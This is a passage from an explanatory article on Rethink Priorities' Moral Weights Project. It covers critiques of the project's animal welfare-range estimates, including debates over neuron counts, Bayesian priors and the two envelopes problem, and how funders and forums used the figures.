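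The other objection concerns functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays the right role in connecting sensation, other mental states and behaviour. A human brain has over 400,000 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's, but this doesn't mean it contains 400,000 fly minds. Evolution shaped the fly's brain to keep a fly alive, whereas it shaped each part of a human brain to contribute a little to a person's behaviour. A fly-sized part of a human brain is therefore very unlikely to have the organisation that a mind needs.

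The three add that if a theory implies that parts of brains have minds, it probably implies that insects and mites have them as well. The average person carries roughly two million mites, which together have about 1% as many neurons as the person's brain, and some 20 quadrillion ants are alive at any time. A donor who took subsystems seriously might therefore have to prioritize small invertebrates over people. This makes the hypothesis a poor argument for spending more on humans, though it doesn't make the hypothesis less likely.

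The philosopher Luke Roelofs questioned the assumption that subsystems don't overlap. If they do overlap, there may be no definite number of minds in a brain. Roelofs also gave an argument that doesn't depend on a theory of consciousness. People who have lost one cerebral hemisphere can still report experiences, so one hemisphere together with the midbrain can evidently be conscious without the other hemisphere. An intact brain contains two such systems, which share a midbrain.

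One of the three co-authors, replying in a personal capacity, agreed about overlap and said they had left it out for simplicity. The co-author proposed rules against double counting, such as letting each neuron help identify only one subsystem. The count would then rise no faster than the number of neurons. The co-author also said that doubling or tripling the number of minds to account for hemispheres would hardly affect comparisons between species. This seems right, particularly since chickens also have two hemispheres. Roelofs's case makes the first premise plausible for a few large parts of the brain, but a ratio of 17 or 389 requires hundreds or millions of small ones.

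### What happened to the advice

The project followed Shriver's recommendation and kept neuron counts as one of its nine models. Duffy calculated the estimates with and without that model, using a slightly different run from the one behind the published figures.

| Species | Median without neuron counts | Median with | 5th percentile without | 5th percentile with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
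| Pigs | 0.565 | 0.512 | 0.199 | 0.005 |
| Chickens | 0.368 | 0.327 | 0.086 | 0.002 |
| Salmon | 0.079 | 0.055 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Shrimp | 0.045 | 0.029 | 0.001 | 0 |

Duffy describes the drop in the medians as slight, which is true for pigs and chickens, but the median for shrimp falls by about a third. The lower bounds fall much further.

The small effect on the medians is little evidence of whether neuron counts are a good proxy. A model that gives an animal almost nothing can lower the average by only about its own share of the weight, here one ninth. To cut the average for chickens to a tenth of what it would be without neuron counts, the team would have had to give them about 90% of the weight. Fischer similarly replied to the critical post that the team could emphasise neuron counts considerably more without much impact on the results. A commenter on the post objected that the weights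 are close to arbitrary. In the 2024 book, the team assigned 30% to a neurophysiological model, 10% to one that treats all species equally and 60% to one that adds up traits.

The exact neuron count mattered little, as the salmon estimate shows. The team used 8 to 13 million neurons, a range taken from zebrafish because nobody had counted a salmon's. A zebrafish weighs less than a gram and a salmon can weigh three kilograms, so Fischer called the number the lowest reasonable estimate. When a commenter reran the model with 100 million neurons, the median for salmon rose by 0.001. The rise was probably noise from the random draws, because both counts give values far below that median.

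In a later analysis, *Total number of neurons and welfare of animal populations*, Vasco Grilo fitted a curve to the book's welfare ranges. He found that an animal's neuron count as a fraction of a human's, raised to the power 0.188, explained 78.6% of the variance in welfare ranges (on a logarithmic scale). The formula gives a chicken a welfare range of about 0.33. This is very different from weighting animals directly by neuron count, because the small exponent reduces a 390-fold difference in neurons to a threefold difference in welfare range.

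A researcher who had worked on a replication of Alexander's survey replied that many other traits would fit about as well. That study had found a very strong correlation between animals' cortical neuron counts and the moral value people assign to them, but total brain size and the encephalization quotient correlated about as strongly. With so few species, and with most traits rising together, the data can't show which trait matters. Separating them would require animals in which the traits don't rise together, such as birds with small brains and densely packed neurons.

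Grilo agreed and said the exponent matters more than the choice of trait. By his totals, farmed animals have only about 2% as many neurons as humanity, so they count for little with an exponent of 1, as MacAskill proposed. But soil nematodes, tiny worms with about 240 neurons each, together have 169 times as many neurons as all humans. On Grilo's admittedly uncertain assumptions about how well soil animals live, their welfare outweighs that of humans for any exponent up to 1.24.

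## How did funders and forums receive the project?

Rethink Priorities published the project on the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers mostly welcomed it. Fischer posted the estimates on 23 January 2023, and the post has since received a score of 351 from readers' votes. One of the forum's curators featured the post, while agreeing with much of what Joel had said about non-hedonic goods.

The chart that accompanied the estimates caused trouble because it was easy to misread as showing that one person equals three chickens. A commenter predicted this misunderstanding and asked for a prominent warning on the chart and in the Twitter thread announcing the results. Rethink Priorities then added a clarification to the thread. Fischer also complained of seeing equations such as "100 humans = ~33 chickens". Even if the figures were exchange rates, that equation would be backwards, since at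 a rate of 0.332, 100 chickens would equal about 33 humans.

### Can a reader simply start from different beliefs?

In *A Bayesian Adjustment to Rethink Priorities' Welfare Range Estimates*, Sempere (2023) asked how much the chicken figure should change the views of someone who already cares very little about chickens. Sempere began with a 40% chance of not caring about chicken suffering at all and a 60% chance of caring about a moment of it between 1/5,000 and 1/100 as much as about a moment of human contentment.

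He gave the project a 50% chance of having gone wrong, in which case he treated 50,000 possible results as equally likely. If it had gone right, its figure should be within a factor of ten of the true one. Bayes' theorem then gives the chance that the project went wrong, given that it published 0.332:

0.5 × (1 ÷ 50,000) ÷ 0.00001005309 ≈ 0.995

The last number in the division is the overall probability, under Sempere's assumptions, that the project would publish that figure. His average value for a chicken rose only from 0.00172 to 0.00196 of a human's.

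Nearly all of this comes from Sempere's starting beliefs. The published figure can be right only if the true value is above 0.0332, and he gave that roughly a 0.2% chance. Even if he had trusted the project at 90% instead of 50%, the same arithmetic would have made it about 95% likely to be wrong. Sempere admitted several shortcuts, including treating welfare ranges as exchange values and ignoring the wide intervals, and warned against taking the result literally.

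Fischer replied that Sempere's prior measured how much he cares about chickens, not how intensely chickens can feel. He thought people should basically ignore their priors about welfare ranges, since these are probably uncalibrated and biased. Otherwise, someone who assigned very little value to other humans could use the same method to dismiss evidence that those humans matter.

Fischer is right that the two quantities differ. But if a belief about how intensely chickens feel is poorly calibrated, that is a reason to hold it loosely, not to ignore it. The project's researchers also had to make judgements when they chose the traits and weighted the models. Sempere's narrower point holds too, since a donor who knowingly gives chickens little weight for reasons other than their capacity to feel need not adopt the project's figures.

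### Objections to the method

Some critics objected that the reviewers scored each trait as present or absent, although many traits come in degrees. One example is reversal learning, the ability to drop a response that used to earn a reward and switch to another. Rethink Priorities accepted that the results could change significantly if reversal learning had ten levels and shrimp reached only the second. The team also accepted that the shortage of negative findings might justify cutting the estimates by 25–50%, but not by 90%.

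Bees scored higher than salmon, which the team found implausible. The team kept the result because it knew of no principled way to correct it and the intervals for bees and salmon overlap heavily. One commenter suspected that the sentience adjustment was responsible. The team had used its starting probability for crabs for salmon and carp as well, which would lower the scores of both fish.

Another commenter asked whether the team thought one model was true for every species or that different models might suit different animals. The answer matters when combining estimates for two species. If one model is true for all of them, the pig and chicken figures rise and fall together. This correlation makes the total harm of eating both more uncertain and the effect of switching from one to the other less uncertain. Separate intervals for each species can't show the correlation.

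Carl Shulman raised a more basic problem, the two envelopes problem. When the ratio between two animals' welfare ranges is uncertain, its average depends on which animal's value is held fixed. Suppose there is a 99% chance that an elephant's welfare range is 100 times a fruit fly's and a 1% chance that it is a million times as large. The elephant's range averages about 10,100 times the fly's if the fly's value is held fixed, but only about 101 times if the elephant's is.

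- With the elephant fixed at 1, the fly is worth 0.0099 on average, so one elephant equals about 101 flies.
- With the fly fixed at 1, the elephant is worth 99 + 10,000 = 10,099 flies on average.

The project set the value of humans at 1. Shulman argued that this almost guarantees a high value for small animals, because a hypothesis that gives them almost no value can barely lower their average. He therefore found the results uninformative.

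Fischer answered that the team had considered the problem at length and still thought its approach worth developing. He added that less intelligent animals might need stronger pains to keep them out of danger, so some hypotheses support the opposite conclusion. He wanted a method that wouldn't let an unlikely hypothesis decide the outcome just because it posits the largest difference. Shulman replied that he did not regard his hypothesis as a remote possibility.

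The published medians avoid the inconsistency, since inverting every ratio just inverts the median. This works because a median doesn't reflect how large the unlikely differences are, but Shulman wants to count their size. A donor who maximises expected welfare needs an average, so the objection remains serious for the project's main audience.

### Did the team favour animals?

In October 2024 Nick Laing, who runs an organisation for human welfare, argued in *Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly* that the team had made four animal-friendly choices. It had recruited researchers sympathetic to animals, including Shriver and Fischer. It had also assumed hedonism, given little weight to neuron counts, and treated a behaviour as equally strong evidence of feeling in a pig and in a person. Laing thought different choices could lower the medians by a factor of 5 to 500.

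The newest point concerns the size of an experience. A human's fear might be more intense than a shrimp's, or it might be equally intense but what the economist Phil Trammell calls a bigger experience. Laing noted that the medians closely match the share of traits an animal has, multiplied by its probability of sentience, so discounting the behavioural evidence would directly lower the results. The size of his discount, a factor of between two and ten, was a guess.

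Fischer replied that the issue was whether the choices were wrong, and that Laing had offered little evidence of that. He also pointed to choices that lowered the estimates for animals, such as counting unknown traits as absent and giving no credit for senses that humans lack. Laing doubted that any of these would change the results by more than a factor of two.

In his reply, Fischer answered the charge that the figures are too high, but not the worry about who produced them. He asked for a reason to think another team would reach a very different answer. The best way to find out would be to have another team produce its own figures.

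In a sceptical 2026 post, Brobin accepted Shriver's case against neuron counts but still recommended very low confidence in the estimates. Brobin pointed out that replacing the 48 traits in the book's additive model with 5,000 narrow ones would probably favour cognitively sophisticated animals. Taking a logarithm or an exponential of the scores would also change them greatly. An animal with half the traits scores 0.5 if welfare rises in proportion to the count and 0.125 if it rises with the cube of the count, and the list of traits doesn't show which is right. Fischer agreed with the limitations and said the team had flagged several from the start.

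### What did Open Philanthropy do with the research?

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, very probably paid for much of the project. It recommended two grants to Rethink Priorities, totalling $315,500 over two years, for research on moral weight and moral patienthood (which beings matter morally). Good Ventures' *Rethink Priorities — Moral Patienthood and Moral Weight Research* dates the award to March 2021, two months before the project began. Neither record mentions the project, but the subject, date and duration fit. Open Philanthropy later recommended a $15,000 grant, which explicitly mentions the project, to make the project's book free to read.

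The funder hoped the research would help it choose among causes. In 2023 Ariel Simnegar, a forum member, argued that the funder should act on the results by moving most of its "neartermist" money (money for present-day problems) to animals over several years. Animals had been receiving an average of 17% of that money.

Simnegar combined the project's welfare ranges with an analysis of cage-free campaigns and concluded that the campaigns were about 1,000 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities. Neither rejecting hedonism nor valuing human welfare more highly would close that gap on its own, because a donor would have to discount animal welfare about a thousandfold. Simnegar asked the funder to say which view it held that would justify such a discount.

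Emily Oehlsen, who led the funder's grantmaking in global health and wellbeing, replied, "We don't use Rethink's moral weights." The funder's own weights were lower and drew partly on earlier work by Luke Muehlhauser, one of the two investigators for the 2021 grants. Oehlsen put the gap between the best additional spending on animals and on people at no more than a factor of ten, which was within the margin of error.

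Part of the disagreement was about the value of additional funding rather than moral weights. Oehlsen thought the next dollar spent on farm animals did only about a fifth as much good as the average dollar in the analysis Simnegar relied on, because the funder had already taken many of the strongest opportunities. If the true gap is tenfold, this difference explains a factor of five out of the 100 that need explaining. The remaining factor of 20 must come from the moral weights, the assumed balance between good and bad experiences, and the numbers of humans and chickens affected. She also said that the funder's old estimate of 200 hens spared per dollar came from a quick calculation in 2016, which weakens any argument that still uses it.

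Oehlsen calculated that Simnegar's figure implies that 0.85 years of a hen's life under the reform equal a year of human life. The project's chicken estimate alone can't produce that figure. If welfare is symmetrical, lifting a hen from her worst possible state to neutral for a year averts at most 0.332 DALYs, so matching one human year would take at least three hen-years. Simnegar's conclusion therefore also depends on assuming that a hen's suffering extends much further below neutral than a human's wellbeing rises above it.

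Open Philanthropy also doubted that it should equalise returns across causes. It practised "worldview diversification", dividing its money among several moral outlooks, and each area had its own funding standard. Oehlsen said a large, well-supported difference would probably change the allocation, though not immediately.

A year later, in *Why I Still Think AW >> GH At The Margin*, Simnegar pointed out that most critics still preferred to give additional money to animal charities. Shulman preferred this because so few other funders support the work. Another critic thought animal charities would be about ten times better than global health charities even if animals were weighted by neuron count. The dispute over welfare ranges therefore matters more for how much of its budget a funder should move to animal welfare than for where the next dollar should go.

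### Who else has used the figures?

Forum writers often cite the estimates. Laing counted seven references in the first 15 posts of a debate week in 2024. He also wrote that 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, had added factory farming to its list of the most pressing problems with the figures as a key factor. The figures therefore helped to determine advice, but a career ranking doesn't directly allocate any money.

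The evidence about grantmakers is weaker. In a comment on Laing's 2025 post *Do we need a new Moral Weights Project?*, Vasco Grilo wrote that he understood Animal Charity Evaluators and Ambitious Impact, a charity incubator, to treat the project's welfare ranges as correct to within a factor of ten. He thought the Animal Welfare Fund might do the same, and that Coefficient Giving sometimes used the ranges to check its results. If so, Coefficient Giving's practice has shifted a little since Oehlsen's reply. But this is one outsider's account, and it doesn't link the ranges to any particular grant.

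The project's closest link to spending is a fund run by Rethink Priorities itself. In May 2026 Rethink Priorities (2026) launched a Cross-Cause Fund, which divides donations among animal welfare, global health and the prevention of global catastrophes. Its model includes moral weights, attitudes to risk and how much to discount the future. The organisation has since distributed more than $700,000 according to the model's recommended split. Explicit moral weights therefore helped to direct this money, though the other inputs make it hard to tell how much they changed the split.

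### What has changed since 2023?

The 2024 book kept the basic method, as Rethink Priorities acknowledged when announcing it, but some of the numbers changed. According to Grilo, the book puts the welfare range of shrimp at 8.0% of a human's, compared with the earlier median of 3.1%. The book also includes a model that treats all species equally, which the team had left out in January 2023, partly because critics could accuse them of biasing the results towards animals. The model has a 10% weight, which in a simple weighted average would by itself add 0.1 to every animal's score before the adjustment for sentience.

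In a 2025 post, Laing called for a new project with an independent team that included sceptics and excluded the original researchers. Other commenters agreed that too many decisions rested on one study. One thought smaller studies would be enough, for example on whether invertebrates can feel unbearable pain. Fischer welcomed other approaches but preferred a single consortium, because the full problem is too big for small teams. He blamed a lack of funding for the absence of updates. A consortium has practical advantages, but including the original team would make it a weaker test of that team's judgement.

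Fischer also hoped to reuse the statistical approach of the Digital Consciousness Model, which Rethink Priorities built to assess AI systems. Earlier, in 2023, when a forum reader asked about welfare ranges for systems such as GPT-4, Fischer called the problem "basically intractable given hedonism" for now, because there was no reason to think any state of an AI system is of the same type as an animal's feeling.

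More recent critics have asked how simple an organism can be before the method stops applying. *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants* argues that the project's assumptions would make microbes matter far more in total than people or farmed animals. It reports that Fischer thinks the method doesn't apply to silkworms or anything equally simple. That limit would avoid the conclusion about microbes, but it would also exclude silkworms, which were one of the 11 kinds of animal in the published table.

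Researchers at Welfare Footprint have questioned how much can be inferred about the intensity of an animal's feelings from a long list of its abilities. They distinguish the *range* of feeling, the greatest intensity an animal can reach, from its *resolution*, how finely the animal can tell intensities apart. This resembles the distinction between expansion and compression that Shriver took from Shevlin.

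A forum post from August 2026 illustrates the problem by describing an animal that has only two levels of pain. Mild hunger and the fear of drowning are both level 1, and starvation is level 2. If the animal is mildly hungry and sees a leaf floating on a puddle, it may well risk its life for the leaf. Evolution could fix this by adding a level between the two, which would improve resolution without changing the worst pain. It could also make the fear of drowning stronger, which might require a wider range. An observer who saw the animal make better choices afterwards could not tell which had happened.

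Many of the project's traits are cognitive abilities of this kind. If they mostly indicate resolution, they are poor evidence of how bad an animal's pain can get, and the direction of the error is unclear. Fischer had already said that the cognitive traits were a main reason for the large gaps between humans and many invertebrates, and that using traits more closely tied to pleasure and pain would shrink those gaps. Welfare Footprint has begun to estimate the upper limit of pain separately for different groups of animals, using its Affective Ceiling Approach. Its first tool is a customised version of ChatGPT, which the researchers describe as experimental and temporary.
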